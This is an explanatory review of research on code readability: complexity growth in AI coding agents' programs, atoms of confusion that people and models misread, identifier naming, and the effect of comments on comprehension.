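Reviews of the field are inconclusive, perhaps partly because results depend so much on the model. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) synthesised 24 studies and found reports of both better and worse maintainability and complexity.

### Projects that grow

A function can be readable on its own while the program around it gets harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It then extends the tool to support JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, fix what it finds, and finally handle Go, Rust and Java. At each stage the agent sees only the new requirements and its own earlier code, so it has to work with its early design decisions.

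The benchmark measures two kinds of decline. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. To calculate it, each function gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

The function that counts overdue invoices, with a complexity of 4 and seven lines, has a mass of about 10.6. If a program contained ten functions like it and one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, the large function would have a mass of 200 and the ten small ones would total about 106. The erosion would be 200 ÷ 306, or 0.65. Splitting the large function into pieces that each score 10 or less would reduce erosion to zero, even if the pieces were no easier to follow.

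The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as working out a minimum by hand when the language has a built-in function for it.

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models: Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, six OpenAI models from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, Composer 2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and MiniMax M2.7. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of 10 or more grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because it handled seven command-line options with near-identical blocks of code instead of one shared helper. Verbosity rose mostly because this kind of duplication nearly doubled, while the wasteful patterns hardly became more frequent.

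For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects. These averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars scored about the same as famous ones. Human code often declined too, with erosion rising in 53% of the projects.

The agents' scores rose several times faster per step than the human projects' scores, but a step for an agent is a whole new set of features, while a step for a human project is the gap between two commits in a random sample from its history. The comparison of the scores themselves is therefore more convincing than the comparison of how fast they rose.

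The default prompt only asked agents to solve the problem and keep track of the software their code depended on. When a prompt also listed the kinds of bloat to avoid, the code improved a great deal:

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passed | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Default | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Avoid bloat | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
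| GPT-5.4 | Default | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Avoid bloat | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Default | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Avoid bloat | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

With the bloat prompt, code from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had less erosion than the average human project. Asking the agent to write a plan first helped less. In general, neither prompt stopped the code from getting worse from stage to stage. Only GPT-5.4 with the bloat prompt finished with better code than it started with.

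GPT-5.5 also passed 18 stages instead of 29. That would be a lot to give up for tidier code, but part of the drop may be an artefact, because Orlanski and colleagues used each model's best run with the default prompt as the baseline.

Newer models have cut verbosity more than erosion. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page had these scores in November 2026:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passed | Cost per stage |
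|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 0.23 | 14.8% | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.35 | 14.3% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 | 12.8% | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 | 13.3% | $7.91 |

At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra writes less verbose code than the average human project, but its erosion is far above the human average of 0.34. More reasoning lowers both verbosity and erosion for Astra and Opus 5.5, at three to four times the cost. The older GPT-5.5 reached an erosion of 0.21, lower than any of these runs, when it was given a list of bloat to avoid. The leaderboard doesn't list the prompt used for each run, but the gap suggests that agents can write less concentrated code than they do by default.

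SlopCodeBench involves no people, whereas in real projects people review and rewrite what agents produce. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They used difference-in-differences, which measures how much each project changed after adopting Cursor, then subtracts the change over the same period in 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted it. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, the remaining difference is the effect of Cursor.

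After adjusting for lines of code, He and colleagues estimate that Cursor raised a project's total cognitive complexity by 41.6% and its number of static-analysis warnings by 30.3%. Both increases lasted. Projects also added three to five times as much code in the first month, but that effect was gone after two months. The share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly, unlike in SlopCodeBench. Human reviewers may have caught the copying, or the analysis tool may have missed it, since it usually counts only blocks of at least ten duplicate statements.

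We don't know which models wrote the code, because Cursor lets each developer choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they belong to an earlier generation. The researchers counted a project as using Cursor if it contained Cursor's settings files, which show that somebody on the project tried the tool but not how much anyone used it. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The result is good evidence that early agents made real projects more complex by Sonar's metric, but weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

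### Changes that agents call readability improvements

Agents sometimes edit existing code to make it more readable. In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 1.4 million commits by five coding agents for messages with words such as "readability" or "clarity", and 0.3% matched. They don't name the agents' underlying models. They then computed metrics for the code before and after 403 of the matching commits, all of which changed Python files.

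By those metrics, the code usually got worse. The Maintainability Index fell in 56.1% of the commits. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in only 9.7%, and the number of lines grew in 71.5%.

The agents may have failed at what they set out to do. Two of the researchers classified a sample of 231 commits by hand and found that 42.4% addressed logic that was too long or complex, compared with 18.2% in an earlier study of readability improvements by people. If agents try to simplify logic that often, cyclomatic complexity should fall in far more than a tenth of their commits.

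Alternatively, the commits may have improved readability in ways the metrics don't measure. About a quarter of the sampled commits addressed documentation, and 14.3% addressed names. Replacing a vague name with a clear one everywhere it appears changes neither metric, and adding an explanation adds lines. Splitting a long function into two adds one to a file's total cyclomatic complexity, because the count for every function starts at one. Some commits also included unrelated work, which may have added complexity.

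The second reading explains much of the fall in the Maintainability Index. The median change was only −0.12 points, but the average was −3.25, so a minority of large drops accounts for most of the average decline. The rise in cyclomatic complexity is harder to dismiss, since better names and comments wouldn't affect it. Some of the rise may come from added checks, as 12.6% of the sampled commits dealt with logging and monitoring, compared with 4.7% of the human ones. To find out whether the code became easier to work with, researchers would have to give one group of developers the old version and another the new, ask both to make the same change, and compare their times and errors.

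## Which small code patterns mislead readers?

One short expression can make a reader misunderstand a whole function. An atom of confusion is a tiny code pattern that people misread more often than an equivalent plain version. The language defines exactly what the pattern does, but many readers expect a different result.

Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues thought style guides relied too much on expert opinion, so in *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017) they looked for misleading patterns by experiment. Two researchers searched the winning entries of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entrants try to write the most confusing program, and chose as candidates the 19 patterns that both found confusing. For each candidate, the team prepared three short programs that contained it and three counterparts that printed the same output without it. The variables had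 names like `V1` and `V2`, so misleading names could not cause readers' errors.

The researchers asked 73 people what the programs would print. For 15 of the 19 candidate patterns, participants made significantly more mistakes on the version with the pattern. A number with a leading zero had the largest effect. In C, `013` is a base-8 number, so a program that prints it in decimal prints 11. The rate of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower for this version than for the one that used `11`. For the weakest confirmed pattern, a bare number used as a condition, the drop was 10 points. The four patterns without a significant effect included lines of code that do nothing and variables that never change.

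A second experiment used four complete contest-winning programs, with their layout and names tidied up. The 43 participants gave up a quarter as often on versions without the atoms as on versions with them, and were five times as likely to get all the output right. Atoms are far more frequent in these programs than in ordinary code, so the benefit in a normal project would be smaller.

### Three patterns in detail

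This C fragment contains an assignment inside a condition:

```c
int stock = 5;
if (stock = 3)
    printf("reorder %d", stock);
else
    printf("enough %d", stock);
```

In C, `==` compares two values and a single `=` stores one. The condition therefore sets `stock` to 3. The assignment itself also has the value 3, and C treats any number except zero as true, so the program prints "reorder 3". Someone who reads `=` as "equals" sees 5 compared with 3 and predicts "enough 5". The plain version puts the assignment on its own line:

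```c
stock = 3;
if (stock != 0)
```

The GNU coding standards advise against assignments in `if` conditions but allow them in `while` conditions. Gopstein and colleagues measured an effect size of 0.64 for assignments in `if` conditions and 0.52 for those in `while` conditions. They count anything above 0.5 as large, so their data give little support for treating the two differently.

Another common pattern is the post-increment, which uses a variable and changes it in the same expression:

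```java
int next = 5;
int ticket = next++;
```

Here `ticket` becomes 5 and `next` becomes 6, because `next++` hands over the old value before adding one. The typical wrong answer is that `ticket` is 6. Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, found that 17 of 31 answers were wrong for programs with this pattern, against 3 of 35 for the plain versions. On two of the questions, most of those who explained a wrong answer had confused `next++` with `++next`, which adds one first. The plain version leaves no room for that mistake:

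```java
int ticket = next;
next += 1;
```

Operator precedence causes errors when a reader has to remember which operation comes first. The expression `2 - 4 / 2` equals 0, because division comes before subtraction, but a reader who works from left to right gets −1. Fewer people remember the order for logical operators. In C, `0 && 1 || 2` means `(0 && 1) || 2`, which is true, but a reader who groups the last two terms first gets false. Adding the parentheses is enough to fix the problem.

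### Why complexity scores miss these patterns

None of the three repairs changes the function's cyclomatic or cognitive complexity. The stock example has one `if` before and after, the ticket example has no decisions, and parentheses don't affect either metric. Splitting the ticket line in two worsens the Maintainability Index. In a seven-line function, the extra line alone lowers the index by about 2 points.

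Cognitive complexity scores can be lower for the pattern that people misread. The conditional operator packs an if-else into one expression, as in `fee = (member == 1) ? 2 : 5`. Under Sonar's rules it adds one point, while the same choice written as an `if` with an `else` adds two. An agent could meet a strict complexity limit by switching to the conditional operator, which caused more errors in C.

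In the loop experiment that Feitelson recounts, ending a loop at `i <= n-1` instead of the equivalent `i < n` produced about 20% more errors, although the change doesn't affect either complexity score.

### Which patterns held up in other studies

Langhout and Aniche repeated the C experiment in Java with 132 computer science students, mostly beginners. They couldn't translate seven of the C candidates, often because Java doesn't allow them. For example, Java requires a true-or-false value in a condition, so the stock program would not compile. They also added two patterns of misleading indentation.

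The table compares the main patterns. The effect in C runs from 0 to 1. For the confirmed atoms with the largest and smallest effects, it equals the drop in the share of correct answers.

| Pattern | Effect in C | Wrong in Java with the pattern | Wrong in Java without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with a leading zero | 0.60 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 22 |
| `&&` or `\|\|` used in place of an `if` | 0.41 | 22 of 27 | 8 of 28 |
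| Post-increment | 0.34 | 17 of 31 | 3 of 35 |
| Type conversion | 0.29 | 13 of 23 | 1 of 19 |
| Conditional operator | 0.23 | 6 of 29 | 0 of 27 |
| Pre-increment | 0.16 | 17 of 34 | 10 of 37 |
| Operator precedence | 0.14 | 4 of 18 | 1 of 32 |
| Omitted curly braces | 0.14 | 13 of 32 | 4 of 31 |
| Variable reused for another purpose | 0.12 | 12 of 25 | 18 of 32 |

Seven of the 14 Java patterns caused significantly more errors. The conditional operator, operator precedence and reused variables did not, although the C experiment had confirmed all three. For the first two, the effect was in the same direction as in C, but the samples were small. Reused variables look like a real failure to replicate, since students did slightly worse on the version meant to be clearer.

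Code rewritten to avoid a confusing pattern can also confuse readers. Langhout and Aniche replaced an octal number's leading zero with `Integer.parseInt("13", 8)`, which almost half the students got wrong. When other students compared the two versions side by side, more of them called the rewrite confusing than the original.

Students' opinions were a poor guide to their errors on other patterns too. More than half the answers were wrong for code that converts types, such as turning 1.99 into the whole number 1, but only 8 of 28 students found that version more confusing. Meanwhile, 71% disliked arithmetic used in place of logic, such as multiplying two differences to check that neither is zero, but only 4 of 28 answers were wrong. A team that bans whatever its reviewers complain about would ban the arithmetic and keep the type conversion.

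Da Costa (2023) tracked novices' eyes as they read Python code. Clarifying operator precedence cut the time they spent on that part of the code by 38.6% and the number of attempts they needed by 28%. So unclear precedence probably slows beginners down, though the Java study couldn't confirm that it causes them to make mistakes.

The error rate on a single snippet is only a rough measure of how much its pattern confuses readers. For *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) had 14 students and professionals talk through snippets from the original C experiment. Some participants got the right output without understanding the code, and others made mistakes on an unrelated part of the snippet. Comparing each snippet with an equivalent version without the pattern removes much of this noise, because unrelated difficulties mostly appear in both versions.

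### Real projects and bug fixes

These patterns are common in C code. In *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018) searched 14 large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, and found one of these patterns every 23 lines on average. Some style guides even allow them. Those of Linux and NASA, for example, let programmers omit curly braces.

Commits that fixed bugs were 1.25 times as likely to remove atoms as other commits. That could mean atoms cause bugs, but a bug fix might also remove an atom just because it rewrites the line containing it.

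Evidence from Java favours the second explanation. *Reevaluating the Defect Proneness of Atoms of Confusion in Java Systems* (Shi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 76,610 pull requests (proposed changes) from six open-source projects. Bug fixes removed atoms more often than other changes did, but they also added them more often, which the C study had not counted. The researchers found no conclusive link between atoms and defects. They also cite an inspection by Pinheiro and colleagues of 77 atoms that developers had removed while fixing or improving Java code. Only nine of those atoms were related to the reason for the change.

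The experiments show that people misread these patterns, but not that the misreadings often cause bugs. Developers at work can run the code and use its tests and real identifiers to understand it. The participants had only the text, and someone who reviews an agent's change by reading it is closer to their position.

### Do AI models write and misread these patterns?

No one seems to have published a count of how often current models write atoms of confusion. Much of the research on AI-written code uses Python, which rules out several of the worst ones because it has no `next++` and rejects `013` and `if stock = 3` as errors. We can therefore infer little from Python results about what agents write in C, C++ or Java.

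Evidence on whether models misread the patterns is also limited. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, November 2026) is a pilot study that used code from three C++ libraries. It tested GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5 in GitHub Copilot and Gemini Flash 3.5, which are not the strongest current models. Each model predicted the output of five programs per pattern, with and without the pattern in the code.

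The leading zero misled models as well as people. ChatGPT's score fell from five correct to two and Copilot's from five to four, and the models sometimes explained base-8 numbers as decimal. Omitting braces lowered ChatGPT's and Copilot's scores by one each. No model's score fell on increments or operator precedence. Each pattern had only five programs, so a drop of one could be chance, but the results suggest that models have little trouble with some code that people misread. If so, an agent that checks its own work may not notice that its reviewer will misread `next++`.

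A model's probabilities may be more informative than its answers. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025), Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to measure the perplexity of each token in 72 pairs of Java snippets. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model assigns it. In one pair, the highest perplexity in the relevant expression was 1 in the plain version and 555 in the confusing version, which changed a variable in the middle of a calculation.

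The researchers compared these values with brain recordings of 24 programmers from an earlier experiment by Bergum and colleagues, *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024). The signal they used also appears when people read a sentence with an unexpected but plausible ending. Perplexity correlated with the strength of the signal at 0.47 for confusing snippets, but only 0.05 for plain ones. This is compatible with the pilot study, since a model can give a token a low probability and still work out correctly what the code does.

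Abdelsalam and colleagues then used peaks in perplexity to find confusing code automatically. The method found 64% of the known atoms, but it flagged almost as many places in the plain snippets (112) as in the confusing ones (115). Some of the extra places may be hard to read, because perplexity there correlated modestly with the brain signal. Still, a warning tool based on this method would interrupt programmers about as often over plain code as over confusing code.

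Ordinary tools catch some atoms by fixed rules. The C compiler GCC can warn about misleading indentation and about missing parentheses in nested logic. In 2019, as Langhout and Aniche recount, the developer Jonathan Wakely proposed another warning for expressions like `2^16`. People write this to mean 65,536, but in C `^` compares the two numbers bit by bit, and the result is 18. For Java, Mendes, Viana and Rocha built a tool called BOHR to find atoms specifically. It is unclear how much of the full list a typical team's linter covers.

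Once a tool has found an atom, a model can usually remove it. In the pilot study, van de Wetering and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Copilot 20 snippets per pattern and ran each library's tests on the results. Most removals worked, but the conditional operator and reused variables were among the exceptions. Reused variables are hard because the model has to follow the variable's role through the whole function. Nested conditional operators also caused trouble for earlier models in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (2025), where some attempts to untangle them produced code that didn't compile or failed its tests.

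A linter that flagged all 15 confirmed atoms would print more than 40 warnings per thousand lines in C projects like those Gopstein and colleagues searched. A short list is more practical. The best candidates are leading zeros and logical operators used in place of an `if`, which had large effects in C and which readers answered wrong about 80% of the time in Java.

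## How much do names matter, and how good are the names AI chooses?

The experiments on atoms of confusion left out meaningful names, but real code is full of them. Avidan and Feitelson's *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* cites a finding that identifiers make up about a third of the tokens and two thirds of the characters in large open-source projects.

Control flow shows what the computer does and in what order, but not what the data stands for. Feitelson gives the example of a function that handles strings, which could be people's names, addresses or the text of emails. Usually only the identifiers show which. Readers also need this information to notice mistakes. *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend* (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 2018) shows the same faulty login function twice, once with single letters as names and once with words. The faulty line compares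 a password with a user, which is clearly wrong when the names are words but looks fine when they are single letters.

### Words, abbreviations and single letters

Hofmeister and colleagues also measured how much words help by asking 72 professional C# developers to find one mistake in each of six short functions. The identifiers were full words (`request`), abbreviations (`rqs`) or unrelated single letters, and every developer worked with all three styles. Developers found mistakes in the logic 19% faster with words than with the other two styles combined. Abbreviations were no better than single letters. The style made no clear difference to finding syntax errors, such as a missing semicolon, which people can spot without understanding the code.

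Single-letter names may slow developers down more in practice than they did in the experiment. Each function in the experiment began with comments that explained its variables, and developers went back to them more often when the names were letters. Most code has no such comments. The result covers only speed, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed to find a mistake after three attempts.

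More detailed names can help further, at least for experienced readers. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve* (2018), 88 Java developers found mistakes in logic about 14% faster with names that combined several words than with short single-word names, but less experienced developers didn't benefit.

Some very short names work well because everyone knows them. *Meaningful Identifier Names* (Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues) extracted variable names from 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found that `i` is very common in loops. A minimum length for all names would ban `i` for no good reason.

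### Misleading names

Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six methods from popular Java libraries, with the method names hidden, and asked what each one did. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while the others began with single letters and got the original names later, in two stages.

For three methods, the original names helped a great deal. One of them finds the first place in a text where any of several strings occurs. Developers who had the names from the start took 2 to 7 minutes to understand it, while those who began with letters in place of the names took 12.5 to 22 minutes.

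The original names of variables in two other methods misled some developers. One method replaces individual characters, using two lists called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. If the first is "ab" and the second is "xy", every a becomes x and every b becomes y. Two of the four developers who started with these names concluded that the method replaces one whole string with another, while everyone who started with letters got it right. The other method shortens a text by cutting out its middle, and uses a whole number called `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string". Of the developers who started with that name, one gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer. Everyone who started with letters succeeded.

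Only a few people read each version, and those who began with letters could see real names before they gave their final answer. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that `a` is better than a misleading name in finished code. It may instead show that people are harder to mislead once they have worked through the logic. That would be little help in code review, where reviewers see the names from the start.

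Avidan and Feitelson found poor names in three of the six methods they studied, though they hadn't been looking for them. The methods came from Apache Commons, Google Guava and the Spring Framework, widely used libraries whose developers were presumably trying to choose good names.

Arnaoudova and colleagues, whose work Avidan and Feitelson summarise, describe names that conflict with the code in type, number or behaviour. `targetSting` conflicts in type, because the name suggests text but the value is a number. A function called `get_user` that returns a list of users would conflict in number. Avidan and Feitelson's example of a conflict in behaviour is a "set" method that returns a value. Arnaoudova and colleagues also studied renamings and found that the vast majority changed the name's meaning at least slightly, so developers seldom rename something only to tidy its style.

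### A misleading name that passes every rule

Suppose a web shop has a function called `validate_user` that checks a password. Someone asks a coding agent to count failed logins, and the agent makes the smallest change that works, which is to add two lines to the existing function:

```python
def validate_user(user, password):
    if password_matches(user, password):
        return True
    user.failed_logins += 1
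    database.save(user)
    return False
```

The name `validate_user` was accurate before the change. It still follows Python's usual style of lower-case words joined by underscores, and at 13 characters it is neither too short nor too long. The function's cyclomatic complexity is only 2. But a programmer who sees a call to it elsewhere will expect it to check the user without changing anything.

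If the login page calls the function twice, every wrong password counts as two failures. A shop that locks accounts after six failures would lock them after three wrong passwords. A reviewer could easily miss this, because the second call looks harmless and the code that writes to the database is in another file.

The agent could rename the function to something like `check_login_and_count_failure`. It could also leave `validate_user` as it was and count failures in a separate function, so the login code would have to call both.

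### What a linter can check

Avidan and Feitelson complain that typical coding conventions deal with the style and format of names and pay little attention to their meaning. Style is also the part that a linter can check most easily:

| Fault | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong case | `validateUser` in Python | The name |
| Bad length or banned word | `data2` | The name |
| Conflict with type | `targetSting` holds a number | The name and the type |
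| Conflict with a convention | A "set" method that returns a value | The name and the return type |
| Missing side effect | `validate_user` writes to the database | The body, the functions it calls, and a judgement of which effects matter |
| Wrong concept | `price` includes tax in one file but not in another | Knowledge of the business |

Researchers have built tools to find method names that don't fully describe what the method does. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025) describes two main approaches. One retrieves code from a large collection for comparison. The other generates a new name from the method's body and checks whether the existing name is consistent with it. The second approach could catch the fault in `validate_user` if the generated name included the counting. It would probably fail if the database write were inside `password_matches`, because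 the body of `validate_user` wouldn't show it. A surprisal score like those in Wang and Barr's model would probably miss the fault in either case, because the language model processes the function's name before the body.

Asking a language model to judge names is simpler, but early results were mixed. *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names* (2025) tested four models on 496 method names from scientific code. Gemini was the most accurate at recognising the names' grammatical patterns, but agreed only moderately with human annotators. When asked for improvements, LLaMA changed many more names than Gemini, which kept most of the originals. All four models favoured names that begin with a verb, such as `validate_user`.

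### The names AI chooses

AI-written names tend to be longer than human ones. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared function names across about half a million tasks. In Java, human names averaged 14.0 characters and ChatGPT's averaged 18.9. In Python, the averages were 14.2 and 17.6. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, wrote the ChatGPT code from a description of each function.

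The study also reports average name lengths in Java of 19.3 characters for DeepSeek-Coder and 13.9 for Qwen-Coder, but these show little about how the two models choose names. Their prompts included the original function's signature, so the models had a human-written name to copy.

Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, compared GitHub projects whose commit messages mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek with projects where they found no such mention. All the projects were created in September 2025. The first group had longer names on average in all six languages studied. In Python, its function names averaged 16.0 characters, compared with 13.7 in the second group. In Rust, the averages were 16.5 and 12.7.

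The first group also followed each language's usual style more closely. In Python, 80% of its function names joined words with underscores, compared with 73% in the other group. In Java, 86% used capitals inside the name, compared with 78%. Naming styles are also becoming more alike in general. By Tamura and Tsugawa's measure, the average difference between two new Python projects fell by about 20% from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025.

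AI tools may not have caused any of these results. A commit message can mention Claude because the program itself uses Claude, and many projects with AI-written code never mention Claude. Still, both studies point towards longer names, and the second also points towards more conventional ones. Such names would pass a linter, but neither study checked whether they accurately described the code.

The fault count by Ye and colleagues is the closest thing to a check of whether names are meaningful. Poor names were more common among the low-scoring AI versions than the low-scoring human ones.

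### Names that go stale

No published study seems to measure how often agents change what a function does without renaming it, as in the `validate_user` example. Two studies of refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) suggest that agents could do this often.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that when a user repeatedly asked agents to refactor code, the agents mostly edited it in place and seldom made recognisable structural changes such as renaming, moving or extracting something. If agents behave the same way when they add features, functions will keep their old names after their behaviour has changed.

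Renaming a function also takes more work than editing its body, because every call to it has to change too. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) found that agents often fail to finish this kind of work. In refactorings of up to about five files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 changed about as many files as the reference solution, but in larger ones they changed too few. They often edited the central files but left out other places that called the code, along with documentation, configuration and test data. In Python, a call that still uses the old name fails only when that line runs. An agent trying to pass its tests therefore has a practical reason to keep the old name.

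### How misleading names affect models

A stale name matters more if the next agent to open the file relies on it. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rely on names by renaming identifiers consistently throughout a piece of code, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. One version used placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and another used names from an unrelated piece of code. The models then had to choose between a description of the code they were shown and a description of the code the borrowed names came from. Random guessing would be right half the time.

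| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could work out the purpose from the code alone. With borrowed names, they chose the description that fitted the names about a quarter of the time. The summaries the models wrote themselves also drifted towards the meaning of the borrowed names. Changes to the prompt and extra training didn't remove this effect.

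Names mattered much less when a few lines of code were enough to determine the answer. Shen and colleagues asked models to identify the type of a single variable in 317 such cases. Replacing the variable's original name with a misleading one changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

But misleading names can also cause errors when the code alone determines the answer. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) had models predict the output of 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had worked on in an earlier study. The table shows the share of correct answers for the two strongest models and for the students, with the students grouped by self-reported experience.

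| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 64% | 52% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45% | 44% | 34% |
| Students: beginner | 34% | 27% | 26% |
| Students: intermediate | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| Students: expert | 40% | 44% | 56% |

Both models lost 10 to 12 points with misleading names and almost nothing with meaningless ones. For the DeepSeek model, most of the loss was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python. Beginners did worse with both kinds of bad names. Experts did better with misleading names, and Le and colleagues think this is because they relied on the code's structure. That is possible, but the "experts" were undergraduates too, and there were so few of them that their improvement could be chance.

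All these models are old or small. Current ones may be harder to mislead, but they are probably not immune. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed readable code from a deliberately scrambled version.

Names in existing code can also affect the code a model writes. According to *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025), example code in the prompt helps mainly when its names have a clear and reliable meaning, and wordy names may distract the model from a useful example. This is a reason not to reward agents for the length of names alone, especially as the names they choose already tend to be long.

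The results with placeholders suggest that a team could check a function's name by replacing it with `func0`, asking a model what the function does, and comparing the answer with the real name. For `validate_user`, a good answer would mention that the function counts failed logins, so the mismatch would be obvious. None of these studies tried this as a review step, so we don't know how many false alarms it would raise.

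## Do AI-written comments help the reader?

Comments have room for information that doesn't fit in a name. The `validate_user` function could keep its misleading name if a comment above it warned that every wrong password adds to a count in the database. But the computer ignores comments, so a useless or wrong comment doesn't stop the program from working.

An inline comment explains the line or few lines of code beside it, which can save the reader from working through them. A docstring describes a whole function, and many editors display it wherever a programmer calls that function. It can tell the programmer what they need to know, such as the unit of a number or what happens when a list is empty, so they don't have to read the function itself.

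Either kind of comment can also record why code is written the way it is. A reader with enough time can work out what the code does from the code alone, but often can't find the reason there, because it lies in a contract, an old failure or a conversation.

### One line with three comments

Suppose a web shop charges a customer's card with the last line below, and that `timeout` counts seconds. Here are three comments that an agent might write for it:

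```python
# Charge the card with a timeout of 30.
# Give up if the bank has not answered within 30 minutes.
# The bank can take 25 seconds. Retrying sooner may charge the customer twice.
response = bank.charge(card, total, timeout=30)
```

The first comment only repeats the code in English. The second is false. A programmer who believed it and wanted a one-minute wait would change 30 to 1, and the shop would give up after one second. The third, if true, helps the reader, because nobody could learn from the line itself that the number shouldn't go below 25.

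### Experiments on comments and comprehension

Programmers tend to expect more benefit from comments than experiments have found. In *Commenting Source Code*, Nielebock, Krolikowski and colleagues asked 277 people, 227 of them professionals, to use, repair or extend pieces of Java code between 7 and 27 lines long. Some participants saw no comments, some saw inline comments, and others saw documentation comments, Java's equivalent of docstrings. The researchers had replaced the names in the code with uninformative ones such as `foo`, which should have made the comments more valuable.

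Comments made almost no difference to speed or accuracy. Among the professionals, accuracy differed significantly on only one of the nine tasks, where comments seem to have lowered it. Without comments, 63 of 66 people solved the task, compared with 56 of 72 with inline comments. Those comments explained the concepts "prefix" and "suffix", and the researchers suspect some readers wrongly matched the two words to the function's two text variables.

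Nielebock and colleagues also reviewed ten earlier experiments. Two found no effect, four found that comments helped (one of them only just), and four found a benefit only under certain conditions. Those conditions were inconsistent, with comments helping only when the code was divided into modules in one experiment and only when it wasn't in another. Most participants were students, and seven of the experiments are from 1996 or earlier.

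In one of the newer studies, by Börstler and Paech, 104 students did about equally well on a comprehension test, which asked them to fill in missing parts of the code, whether the comments were good, bad or absent. But they rated the code with good comments as the most readable and the code without comments as the least.

Comments can also have large effects in both directions that average out to near zero. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect Of Comments On Program Comprehension*, tracked the eyes of 20 students who read 12 Java snippets with and without comments. The effect of comments on performance ranged from a 30% decrease to a 34% increase, depending on the snippet. Up to 23% of the readers' fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) were on comments. The students generally said the comments helped, even on snippets where their performance hadn't improved.

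Comments probably help most when they tell readers something they would struggle to work out themselves. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) reports an experiment in which labels naming the algorithm used in a piece of code improved comprehension. A programmer who knows the algorithm can then recognise the code instead of working out its purpose line by line.

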